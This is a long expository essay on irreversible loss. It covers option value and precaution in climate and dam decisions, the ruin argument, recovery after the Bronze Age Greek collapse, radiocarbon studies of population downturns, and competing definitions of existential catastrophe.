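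Climate policy is such a decision, because carbon dioxide is so hard to remove from the atmosphere. For this reason, several economists had argued that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions more today if they expect to learn more about the damage later. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of the standard conditions that guarantee this result. They then adapted a 1994 model to include uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of learning meant that the best policy was to cut less now.

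A simple example shows how this can happen. A chemical is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, the government must cut pollution by 10 units over two decades, and it refuses to risk falling short. Cutting by a units in one decade costs a². If the government will learn nothing more about the chemical, it has to plan for danger, and the cheapest plan is to cut 5 units in each decade. If scientists will settle the question after ten years, the government minimises the expected cost, a² + ½(10 − a)², because it has only a 50% chance of needing the second cut. The best first cut is then 3.3 units. The government will have to cut another 6.7 if the chemical proves dangerous, but it wastes less effort if the chemical is harmless.

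The smaller first cut makes sense only because the government can catch up later. If it can cut at most 3 units in the second decade, it has to cut 7 in the first, whether or not new information is coming. So the ability to recover from too little early action matters more than irreversibility itself. A lake that clears slowly, or an ice sheet already past its threshold, gives the government less chance to catch up than it has in the models where waiting appears to do little harm.

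Economists have not settled how often the effect fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most economists recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Expecting to learn more is therefore no general argument for either strong or weak climate policy. We need to know how much it would cost to correct each mistake.

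### Precaution has permanent costs too

Many laws and treaties call for governments to take particular care over irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, for instance, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Such statements of the precautionary principle do not specify how much extra care irreversibility justifies.

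In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to make the idea more precise with an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some loss now to keep the "option" to prevent it later. The loss might come from a temporary ban, a smaller project or the cost of emissions cuts that keep a climate target within reach. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, so it has the same conditions and limit. In the dam example, an option that costs 25 is too expensive.

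He proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) supports this partly with evidence that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits come long after they have left office. The paper also relies on the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

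*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) also identifies a problem with any rule against irreversible steps. Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can go back and use the oil in those years. Precautions can also use up resources for good. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one possible use. A government that orders such equipment to prevent a harm cannot get the money back if the harm turns out to be small.

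In their Hells Canyon analysis, Fisher and colleagues assumed that the region would get the same amount of power with or without the dam. Preserving the canyon therefore meant generating the power elsewhere, probably in nuclear plants. They included the cost of handling a nuclear plant's waste heat, but not the unknown cost of disposing of its radioactive waste. Keeping the option of a dam open could thus have left later generations with a different permanent burden. Preserving the canyon may still have been the better choice, but an argument that treats only the dam as irreversible cannot show this.

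Sunstein suggests that people who stress irreversibility are often concerned with more than flexibility. They may mean that the lost thing is different in kind from anything that might compensate for it, as when a species dies out. This does not make it infinitely valuable, but a sum of money cannot describe the loss. He thinks the argument for keeping options open fits climate change best and the argument about distinctive losses fits extinction best. Keeping an option open is useful only when the future is uncertain, but a planner who knew everything about the future could still regret losing a species.

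### The argument from ruin

Critics of ordinary cost–benefit analysis find quasi-option value inadequate for the worst risks. Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that a society should not risk ruin for ordinary benefits. By ruin they mean an irreversible, system-wide loss, which is an absorbing state as described earlier. Even if the chance of ruin is small each time, ruin becomes nearly certain if a society takes the risk often enough.

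If the chance of ruin is p each year, the chance that it happens within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent over a century.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent | 99.3 per cent | over 99.99 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

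Average wealth can keep rising even when ruin is almost certain. Suppose a country's wealth grows by 5 per cent each year it survives, but the country has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything for good. Its expected wealth grows by almost 4 per cent a year, because 1.05 × 0.99 is about 1.04. Yet after 500 years there is a 99.3 per cent chance that it has nothing. Its people live through only one history, while the average keeps rising because the country becomes enormously rich in the few possible histories where it survives.

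A common objection is that the principle would forbid everything, since even crossing a road carries some chance of death. Taleb and colleagues answer that they apply it only to harm that could spread through a whole system, and that cost–benefit analysis is fine for local harm. A flooded canyon is local, so their argument does not rule out the High Mountain Sheep dam. They do apply the principle to genetically modified crops, where their argument depends on whether the crops could cause worldwide, unrecoverable damage. If the chance of that is one in a billion each year, it adds up to only 0.1 per cent over a million years.

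The arithmetic also depends on the yearly risk not falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the total chance of ruin is less than 10 per cent, however long the society lasts. A society could therefore reasonably accept a temporary danger in order to reach a safer position. But it would need evidence that the danger was temporary, because any generation could claim that about its own risks. Treating every new technology as a single bet does not help much either, because a society that accepts a hundred separate 1 per cent chances of ruin faces the same 63 per cent chance as one that lives with a 1 per cent yearly risk for a century.

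A stronger objection is that refusing a risk can also lead to ruin. Suppose a technology adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of ruin but removes another danger that contributes 0.3 points. Refusing it leaves the society more likely to perish, so a rule against accepting any new chance of ruin would lead to the wrong choice. The argument is more useful as a reason to compare total risks over a long period than as a ban on particular actions. Reducing a risk is also worthwhile even if it can't be eliminated. Halving a yearly chance of 1 per cent doubles the average time before ruin from 100 years to 200.

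All of this holds only if the loss is permanent. If a society can recover from a collapse, the table shows only the chance of at least one collapse.

The same arithmetic applies to the canyon, although losing it would not ruin a society. Applicants can try again after every refusal, but a single approval becomes permanent once the canyon is flooded. If a commission had considered a new application every ten years, with a one-in-ten chance of approving each, the canyon would have had about a 65 per cent chance of being flooded within a century. The 1975 act took that decision away from the commission, but a later Congress could still repeal the act.

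## What came back after past societies collapsed

Calculations about ruin apply to a society only if its collapse is permanent, and many past collapses were not. A civilizational collapse is a large and lasting fall in the capacities that sustain a complex society, such as government, trade and specialised skills. Greece collapsed in this way after about 1200 BCE, when its palaces burned, writing disappeared and the population shrank. About four centuries later, Greeks lived in growing city-states and wrote with an alphabet. Archaeologists agree on this outline but dispute the causes, scale and dates.

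### Greece without its palaces

In the thirteenth century BCE, Mycenaean rulers governed much of southern Greece from palaces at Mycenae, Pylos and other centres. Palace scribes kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script whose signs mostly stand for syllables. Nearly all the surviving texts are administrative records, so few people outside the palaces would have had a reason to learn the script. After the palaces fell, writing disappeared from Greece for centuries, as far as anyone can tell.

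The troubles at the end of the Bronze Age included drought, earthquakes, famine, disease and invasion, according to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*. At Pylos, the climate evidence does not clearly tie the palace's destruction to drought. *Late Bronze Age climate change and the destruction of the Mycenaean Palace* (2017) reports that oxygen isotopes from a nearby cave indicate a dry phase of about two decades around 1250 BCE, which the palace administration survived. The isotopes show no clear sign of drought when the palace burned, between about 1200 and 1180. A longer and more severe dry period came about a century after the first, too late to have destroyed the palace, though it may have made rebuilding harder.

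Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects to explaining collapses by a single shock. Most societies had already survived similar shocks, so an explanation also has to account for why they had become fragile. Ecologists can test whether a change in a lake is reversible, but we cannot test this for the Greek collapse because nobody knows which causes would have had to go away.

The size of the fall in population is also uncertain. Murray (2017), in *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, estimates that the core areas of Greece had about 600,000 people in the Bronze Age and about 330,000 at the lowest point. Earlier archaeologists, who relied on the number of known sites, had put the loss at 75 or even 90 per cent. A fall from 600,000 to 330,000 over 200 years is only 0.3 per cent a year, which could happen if deaths and departures slightly exceeded births. A 90 per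 cent fall in a century would require a decline of 2.3 per cent every year.

All these figures rest on weak evidence. A survey of the Southern Argolid found 27 confirmed sites from the Late Bronze Age, but only one definite site from the Protogeometric period, which conventionally begins around 1050 BCE. Few people may have lived there then, but Murray points out that people who moved often or threw away little pottery would leave the same traces. The figure of 600,000 depends on an assumed number of people per hectare of settlement. It may also be too high if many small sites were occupied for only a generation or two, and not all at the same time.

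Greeks imported less after 1200 BC. Murray argues that this was because there were fewer people to produce or buy traded goods, not because trade routes had closed, as many scholars had concluded. If so, trade could recover once enough people had something to exchange, without anyone reopening the routes.

### A different Greece

Trade recovered in the ninth and eighth centuries BCE, and in Murray's account steady population growth began in the eighth. City-states grew up where the palace kingdoms had been. Greeks also began to write again, using an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians, a trading people on the coast of what is now Lebanon. It had far fewer signs than Linear B, and Greeks used it for poems and laws as well as accounts. In Labyrinth Books' description of Eric Cline's *After 1177 B.C.*, the first Olympic Games in 776 BCE mark Greece's resurgence.

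| | Around 1250 BCE | Around 1050 BCE | Around 700 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Palace kingdoms | Villages without palaces | City-states |
| Writing | Linear B | None known | Alphabet |
| Population of the core areas (Murray's estimate) | About 600,000 | About 330,000 | Growing |
| Overseas trade | Extensive | Much reduced | Recovered |

Greece therefore recovered without reversing its collapse. Greeks regained writing without relearning Linear B, and complex government without rebuilding the palace system. This explains why two reviews of Cline's book can seem to contradict each other. Library Journal's *After 1177 BC* lists the Mycenaeans among the societies that never recovered, while ZME Science's *The rise and fall of civilizations* describes city-states that slowly rebuilt themselves from Mycenaean remnants. The first is about a political system, and the second is about the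 region's people and their descendants. The recovery took four centuries, so no one alive when the palaces burned lived to see it.

The four-century estimate for Greece's recovery is disputed. Archaeologists can confidently put the pottery styles of the period in order, but they lack finds that link those styles directly to events with known dates, according to *Towards an Absolute Chronology for the Aegean Iron Age* (Toffolo, Fantalkin and colleagues, 2013). At Assiros in northern Greece, radiocarbon dates put the style that followed the fall of the palaces at around 1300 BCE, about a century earlier than the conventional date (*Dating the End of the Greek Bronze Age*, 2014). Dates from Sindos, another northern site, imply changes to the chronology of the early periods but have less effect on the end of the eighth century (*Radiocarbon dating the Greek Protogeometric and Geometric periods*,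 2020). If the palaces fell a century earlier and the conventional date for the rise of the city-states is right, Greece took about 500 years to recover.

Cline's *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024) compares eight societies in the region and finds that their fates differed. The Hittite empire in Anatolia ended as completely as the Mycenaean kingdoms, but Assyria and Babylonia were resilient, and the Cypriots and Phoenicians transformed themselves. A historian who studied only Greece might conclude that no state could have survived the troubles of the time. Peter Turchin, quoted by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, argues that we can judge the effect of an environmental stress only by comparing all, or at least many, of the societies that faced it.

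### A comparison of 154 downturns

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared population downturns in 16 regions, including Greece, over 30,000 years. They used more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates, according to The New York Times (2024). Plants and animals take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can estimate the age of charcoal, bones or seeds. The researchers assumed that larger populations leave more of these remains, so the number of dated samples from a period indicates how many people lived then.

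The researchers converted each radiocarbon date into a range of probable calendar years, then added up the ranges for each region to produce a curve. They fitted a model of exponential growth to the dates and used it to simulate what the curve should look like. A downturn was a period of more than ten years in which the real curve fell below the range of the simulations. They measured each downturn with two scores, where b is the height of the curve at the start, x is its lowest point and e is its height at the end:

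resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose the curve starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90. Its resistance is 0.43, on a scale from 0 (a fall to nothing) to 1 (no fall). Its resilience is 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no recovery from the lowest point) to 1 (a full return to the starting level). "Resilience" here refers only to the recovery and doesn't include the capacity to absorb a shock, which is measured by resistance.

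The second score is flawed because it treats a distance above the starting level the same as an equal distance below it. A region that ended at 110 would also score 0.6, and one that ended at 150 would score −0.11, lower than a region with no recovery. In 39 per cent of downturns in the Korean Peninsula, the central plains of China and the Caribbean, the curve ended above its starting level by more than it had fallen, which gives a negative score. These still counted as downturns because the growth model predicted an even higher level. Riris and colleagues interpret the negative scores as fast recoveries, but enter them in their statistical analysis as low scores.

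The median downturn lasted 98 years. Almost a third lasted 50 years or less, but 29 lasted more than 500, and one that began in the Near East about 8,200 years ago took more than 2,000 years to reach its lowest point. In about a third of the downturns, the curve fell by more than half. The median resilience was 0.64, equivalent to regaining about 78 per cent of what was lost. In 86 per cent of cases, the curve was still below its starting level when the downturn ended. It could keep rising afterwards, but another downturn often interrupted the recovery.

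Populations with more frequent downturns fell less (resistance) and regained more of what they had lost (resilience). Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than groups who relied on marine foraging or a mixture of sources. Riris and colleagues speculate that people learned from each downturn and passed the knowledge on, but they did not test this.

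The way they calculated frequency could produce much of this result even if nobody learned anything. They numbered the downturns in each region in order, then divided each downturn's number by its length in years and multiplied by 1,000. Suppose two regions are both in their fifth downturn. If one lasts 50 years and the other 500, their frequencies are 100 and 10 per thousand years. The calculation makes short downturns look frequent. Short downturns are probably also shallower, because the curve has less time to fall, so frequency and resistance would rise together. A better test would count the downturns in a fixed period before each one, such as the previous 2,000 years.

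### Why a count of dates is not a census

The radiocarbon record also depends on what archaeologists choose to date. Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, note that archaeologists often date the oldest or youngest sample from a site to find out when a settlement began or ended. Well-funded projects produce more dates, and older remains are more likely to have decayed. Archaeologists also may not bother to date samples from about 800 to 400 BCE, because samples from different years in that period give very similar readings. Much of the Greek recovery falls in these centuries, so a growing population there could leave few radiocarbon dates.

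Heaton and colleagues also reject the summed curves themselves. Researchers make these curves by converting each date separately, as if the samples were unrelated, and adding the results, which can produce peaks and dips that the population never had. Riris and colleagues used a more robust method to fit their growth model, but they still measured each fall and recovery on a summed curve. They accept that the conversion adds noise to their scores, but think it is highly unlikely to bias the scores in one direction.

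Riris and colleagues combined dates from the same site that were within 50 radiocarbon years of each other, so that sites with many dates would not dominate the curve. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* (2020) explains that this treats all sites as equal in size. If 500 people leave ten hamlets for a single town, the curve can fall sharply even though nobody has died. Any such movement into the growing Greek cities would hide part of the recovery. The same paper cites a comparison in which radiocarbon dates and counts of dwellings broadly agreed but differed over short periods. The method is therefore more reliable for changes over many centuries than for a typical downturn of 98 years.

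### Recovery for whom

Population is only one measure of recovery. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. Roman lists signs of that complexity, including specialised occupations, central control, monuments, trade and a single government over a large territory. By Tainter's definition, a society can collapse without losing any people, and regaining its population doesn't mean it has regained its complexity. Some technical knowledge can spread even after complexity is lost. Greeks lost the Linear B script along with the palaces, but ironworking spread through the region in the centuries without them.

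None of these measures includes the welfare of ordinary people. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states lived off taxed grain and forced labour, so their subjects could be better off when the state collapsed. Luke Kemp, in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), likewise argues that many people's lives improved after a collapse, while the elites lost most. If they are right, a recovery that archaeologists identify from new palaces and monuments may have left the people who had to build them worse off.

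We can't tell whether this was true of Greece. The Linear B tablets record what officials needed to know, and no one left a written account of life after the palaces fell. Bones can show diet and disease, but Murray notes that skeletons rarely survive well in Greece's acidic soils. Cline objects to scholars who say there was no collapse, only a "transformation", because that word risks minimising how much people suffered. He and Scott could both be right, since a collapse may kill many people and still leave the survivors' grandchildren freer than their ancestors.

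### From regional collapses to a global one

Cline concludes from the Bronze Age that people can survive a collapse if they are resilient enough to cope, adapt or transform. He recommends backup systems for administration, trade, food production and banking, but admits that people who haven't studied the period would probably suggest the same. The historical evidence matters more for the claim that a global society would eventually recover, but its support for that claim is much weaker.

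Every collapse described here was regional. Greeks could adapt the Phoenician alphabet because Phoenicians were still writing and trading, much as Spain could use power from France to restart its grid. After a global collapse, there might be no intact society to borrow from. The Greeks regained writing after centuries without it, but they might have taken longer, or never done so, if every other society had lost it too.

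Most people in the Bronze Age also grew their own food. When a palace fell, its scribes lost their work, but farmers still had their fields, seed and skills. In an industrial country few people farm, and those who do depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere. Estimating how long such a country would take to rebuild therefore requires evidence other than ancient recovery times. A modern society is safer in one respect. Linear B probably disappeared because so few people knew it, whereas most adults today can read, and libraries all over the world hold copies of the same books.

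The historical record also makes recovery look more common than it was. Suppose 20 societies collapse and ten recover. Archaeologists later find nine of the ten that recovered, because these built cities and left texts, but only three of the ten that did not. They would count nine recoveries in 12 cases, or 75 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent. The record also can't include a collapse that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

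Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns, so their sample provides no evidence about how well a population copes with its first disaster after a long period of stability. They suggest that people learn from repeated downturns, but this offers little reassurance about a danger that nobody has faced before, such as a large nuclear war. The sample also contains less evidence about the most severe losses, because the curve fell by more than half in only about a third of the downturns.

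The New York Times reported that Riris was reluctant to give advice based on the findings. The newspaper added that if civilization is about to enter a 500-year collapse, it will be little comfort that the collapse could have lasted 1,000 years.

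## The definition of existential catastrophe as permanent loss

The most widely used definitions of existential catastrophe would exclude a worldwide collapse like the one in Bronze Age Greece if people rebuilt after four centuries. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the harm is endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or leaves them permanently unable to live the sort of life they want. Car theft is an endurable personal risk, and a fatal car crash is a terminal one. The paper defines existential risks as those that are both terminal and global.

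By this standard, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would both be endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom calls such events extremely horrible and adds that they could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

### Three definitions and three kinds of loss

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares later definitions in this tradition. One is Bostrom's 2013 revision, which changed "annihilate" to "premature extinction" and specified that the potential was for desirable development. The universe will eventually become unable to support life, so without the word "premature", even the end of a species that had flourished until then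 would count as an existential catastrophe.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord does not mention extinction separately, because extinction destroys that potential. He also leaves out the word "permanent", although Greaves reports that he intends the destruction to be permanent. His three kinds of existential catastrophe, also described in Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), depend on permanence in different ways.

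| Kind of catastrophe | What remains | Why the loss might be permanent | How it could prove temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No people | Nobody is left to start again | No known way |
| Unrecoverable collapse | People without a complex society | Survivors lack the means to rebuild | Their descendants rebuild |
| Unrecoverable dystopia | People in a society that is terrible to live in | The regime can defeat every attempt to change it | The regime falls |

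Extinction is permanent as soon as it happens, but calling a collapse or a dystopia existential requires predicting what people will be unable to do for thousands of years. Bostrom gave possible reasons for such a prediction. For example, easily mined fuels and metals might be exhausted after a collapse, or surveillance might be strong enough to protect a world government from revolt. In 2002 he thought sudden extinction was much more likely than humanity surviving with its development permanently blocked.

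Bostrom's 2013 classification also includes recurrent collapse, in which a society keeps recovering but always collapses again before reaching technological maturity. A historian studying any one recovery would see no sign that the whole series was a permanent failure.

### Judging permanence by what happens

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by its actual results, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

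Suppose a dictatorship uses artificial intelligence to take over the world and seems almost certain to last forever. Under this definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe if the dictatorship does last, but not if rebels overthrow it after twenty years and humanity flourishes. People living under the dictatorship therefore can't be sure whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

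The longer the regime lasts, the more confident observers can be that it cannot fall, but they can never be certain. If they start out thinking it equally likely that the regime cannot fall or that it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, then after a century without a revolution they should put the chance that it cannot fall at about 73 per cent. After 500 years, the figure is over 99 per cent. These figures also depend on the observers' starting estimate and on the assumption that a regime that can fall has the same chance of falling every year, which no one could check.

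The definition is still useful despite this uncertainty, because people can try to prevent takeovers that would probably last, just as they can avoid a fall that would probably kill them. Greaves raises the further difficulty that trivial acts can have enormous unforeseen results. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is born later, and one of those people might found a permanent dictatorship. Judged by its results, helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe. She thinks this implication sounds strange but may be harmless, since refusing to help was just as likely to end badly.

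### Judging permanence by what to expect

The alternative is to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. A takeover can then count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if people might later reverse it. In one of Greaves's cases, a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity goes extinct, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it.

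Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 5 and extinction 0, and that before the takeover everyone expected a free future. The expected value afterwards is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed 94 per cent of the expected value, so it was an existential catastrophe even if the regime later falls. Greaves suggests calling its fall an existential eucatastrophe, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that brings an enormous gain in expected value.

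This definition removes the need to wait, but a catastrophe no longer has to be permanent to count as existential. The chance of recovery that the definition allows depends on what counts as a "large fraction". Greaves says that 90 per cent and 50 per cent would both be reasonable choices. With the values above, a threshold of 90 per cent excludes any dictatorship with more than about a 5 per cent chance of falling. A threshold of 50 per cent includes dictatorships with up to a 47 per cent chance of falling, which many people would call recoverable.

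Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on whose probabilities we use. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly a person's evidence supports each possibility. In her example of a secret lock-in, the dictators know that nobody can remove them, while everyone else reasonably hopes for a revolution. Suppose the public puts the chance of lock-in at 10 per cent, so that the future has an expected value of about 90. Then someone leaks proof that the regime can't be removed, and the expected value drops to 5. If any event that lowers expected value this much is an existential catastrophe, then the leak is one, even though it only revealed a lock-in that had already happened.

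Greaves avoids this result with an operation called counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what the leak would cause rather than what we should believe after learning of it. A leak does not make a regime stronger, so the chance of lock-in stays at 10 per cent and the expected value stays at about 90. However, this makes the definition more complicated, and the result can depend on how we describe an event. Given the public's evidence, "a dictator takes over" lowers expected value by about 10 per cent, while "a dictator takes over and nobody can ever remove him" lowers it by 95 per cent.

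Definitions of existential catastrophe as lost potential need a precise meaning of "potential". If it means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling has destroyed none of it. Greaves points out that even extinction might not count as a loss in this sense, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could. This meaning wrongly excludes cases like the dictatorship, because a dictator who acted for the best would resign. Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory meaning of potential is expected value.

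Greaves nevertheless restores permanence in her preferred definition because of an unrealistic example. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in unrelieved torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, but it ends within two centuries. She suggests requiring a permanent loss so that the definition focuses on realistic dangers.

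That requirement can bring back the original problem. If a loss is permanent only when the future still looks ruined at every later date, people again have to wait to find out whether a takeover qualifies. They avoid waiting only if permanence also depends on what the evidence supported at the time of the takeover. The dictatorship that falls after twenty years then still counts as a permanent loss, in the sense that people had good reason to expect it to last.

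### Adding up the risk

Once someone has chosen a definition, they can ask how likely an existential catastrophe is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on the risks of artificial intelligence, divide the total into two parts:

total risk = (chance of catastrophe × chance of no recovery after it) + chance of permanent loss without that catastrophe

"No recovery" here covers extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human influence over civilization's direction. People could permanently lose that influence while remaining numerous and prosperous. The sum needs its second part because this loss could also happen gradually, without a disaster, and leaving that part out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

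The equation is an identity that follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whatever the numbers are and is no evidence that any of them is high or low. It also does not imply that the catastrophe caused the permanent loss. If a society recovers from a nuclear war and an unrelated asteroid kills everyone 300 years later, that history includes both a catastrophe and a permanent loss, although the war did not cause the loss.

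Evidence about the chance that a society never recovers is particularly hard to find. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery from local incidents does not directly measure recovery from a civilization-scale disaster. In the Iberian blackout, for example, engineers had help from France. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a researcher who can show only that a society would still be in ruins after 200 years should report that result, and needs a separate argument to claim that its people could never rebuild.

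The average chance of recovery can also mislead, because it depends on which catastrophes are included. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe this century and a 10 per cent chance that the world would not recover from one. A new policy then prevents most of the milder catastrophes.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of no recovery after one | Risk of permanent loss through catastrophe |
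|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Milder disasters prevented | 4 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Mild disasters more common | 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |

In 1,000 possible centuries, the world at first has 100 catastrophes and fails to recover from ten. The policy prevents 60 of them, including 58 from which the world would have recovered. Of the 40 that remain, eight are permanent. The chance of not recovering from a given catastrophe doubles from 10% to 20%, yet the world is safer because there are fewer permanent catastrophes. In the last row, 100 extra disasters occur and the world recovers from all of them. The average chance of recovery rises, although the risk of permanent loss is the same and many more people suffer. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend judging a policy by its effect on the total risk of permanent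 loss.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) examines how a danger starts causing damage, how it grows into a global catastrophe and how it reaches everyone. These stages also suggest where people can intervene. Prevention can stop the damage from starting, response can stop it from becoming global, and resilience can keep some people alive if it does become global. For a pandemic, prevention might mean safer laboratories, response might mean quarantine, and resilience might mean isolated communities that can feed themselves.

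Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a 20 per cent chance of starting, then a 10 per cent chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and then a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the paper, explains that halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total. That would mean cutting the chance of an outbreak by 10 percentage points, or the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone by only 2.5. A small improvement at the last stage can therefore reduce the risk of extinction as much as a large one at the first.

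This holds only if changing one layer does not affect the others. In the table above, the policy cut the chance of catastrophe by 60 per cent but the risk of permanent loss by only 20 per cent, because it mostly stopped disasters that the world would have survived. Layers can also fail together if they depend on the same power supply or telephones.

Resilience in this scheme also does not guarantee recovery. If a few thousand people survive a pandemic on remote islands, the last layer has prevented extinction, but their descendants may never rebuild a complex society. Under Ord's definition, that could still be an existential catastrophe. A plan against permanent loss therefore has to help people survive and provide what they will need to rebuild.

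### Why permanent loss might matter more

Many scholars who use these definitions believe that reducing the risk of permanent loss is far more important than preventing disasters from which humanity would recover. Bostrom wrote that, for humanity as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". This argument would apply even to a danger that humanity faced only once, unlike the argument from ruin, which concerns taking the same risk repeatedly.

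The argument starts from the number of people who might live in the future. Cremer and Kemp, who criticise it, cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ people if humanity stays on Earth. Suppose one disaster kills 4 billion people and humanity fully recovers, while another kills all 8 billion. The second is twice as bad if we count only people alive today, but about 2.5 million times as bad if we count everyone who would have lived. On this estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion future lives on average, more than the number alive today.

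The conclusion requires several premises. The future has to be long and populous, and most of the lives in it have to be good. Preventing a good life from starting has to be a loss comparable to ending one. People also have to choose by expected value, even when the chance of making a difference is tiny.

The length of the future depends on later risks as well as the present one. If humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, it will last another 1,000 years on average. At about 130 million births a year, that is 130 billion people instead of 10¹⁶, and a one-in-a-million reduction in today's risk saves 130,000 future lives on average. That is still a lot of good, but preventing an ordinary famine might do more. Supporters can reply that later generations may bring the yearly risk close to zero. Ord calls this existential security, and the argument is much stronger if humanity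 can reach it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it is bad if future people never exist. On some person-affecting views, an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who are never born are not deprived of anything. On these views, extinction would still be terrible for those it killed, but preventing a recoverable disaster could matter more if that disaster were several times as likely. Other philosophers think that reducing suffering matters much more than adding happiness, or that humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement.

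Greaves accepts that the badness of extinction is controversial, but replies that even people who doubt it probably need some concept of existential catastrophe. They might not mind humanity ending painlessly, yet still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as one of the worst things that could happen, and they would have to measure its badness against something other than extinction. She also notes that some philosophers argue that extinction would be enormously bad for reasons other than lost well-being. These replies support concern about permanent loss, but not the ratio of 2.5 million to one, which comes from counting possible future people.

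### Objections to the definition itself

Cremer and Kemp argue that the definitions of existential catastrophe build in the values of a small group. They call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach and say it combines total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being), transhumanism (which values moving beyond human biology) and strong longtermism (which says that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now). In one survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

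Their most effective example concerns Bostrom's 2013 classification, in which failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. If humans lived sustainably and as equals for another billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe under this classification, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. Few people would put the two in the same category.

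Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they object to relying on one uncommon view to decide which risks everyone should take. The example does not apply to Ord's definition or to those based on expected value, because they do not specify what makes a future good. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to decide what it wants, a period he calls the Long Reflection.

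Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what that potential is. They concede that almost everyone would reject some futures, such as a nuclear winter. The objection is therefore weak against efforts to prevent extinction, but stronger against classifying particular kinds of society as permanent failures. Someone who values technology might see a return to life without agriculture as an unrecoverable collapse, while someone who doesn't might find it acceptable.

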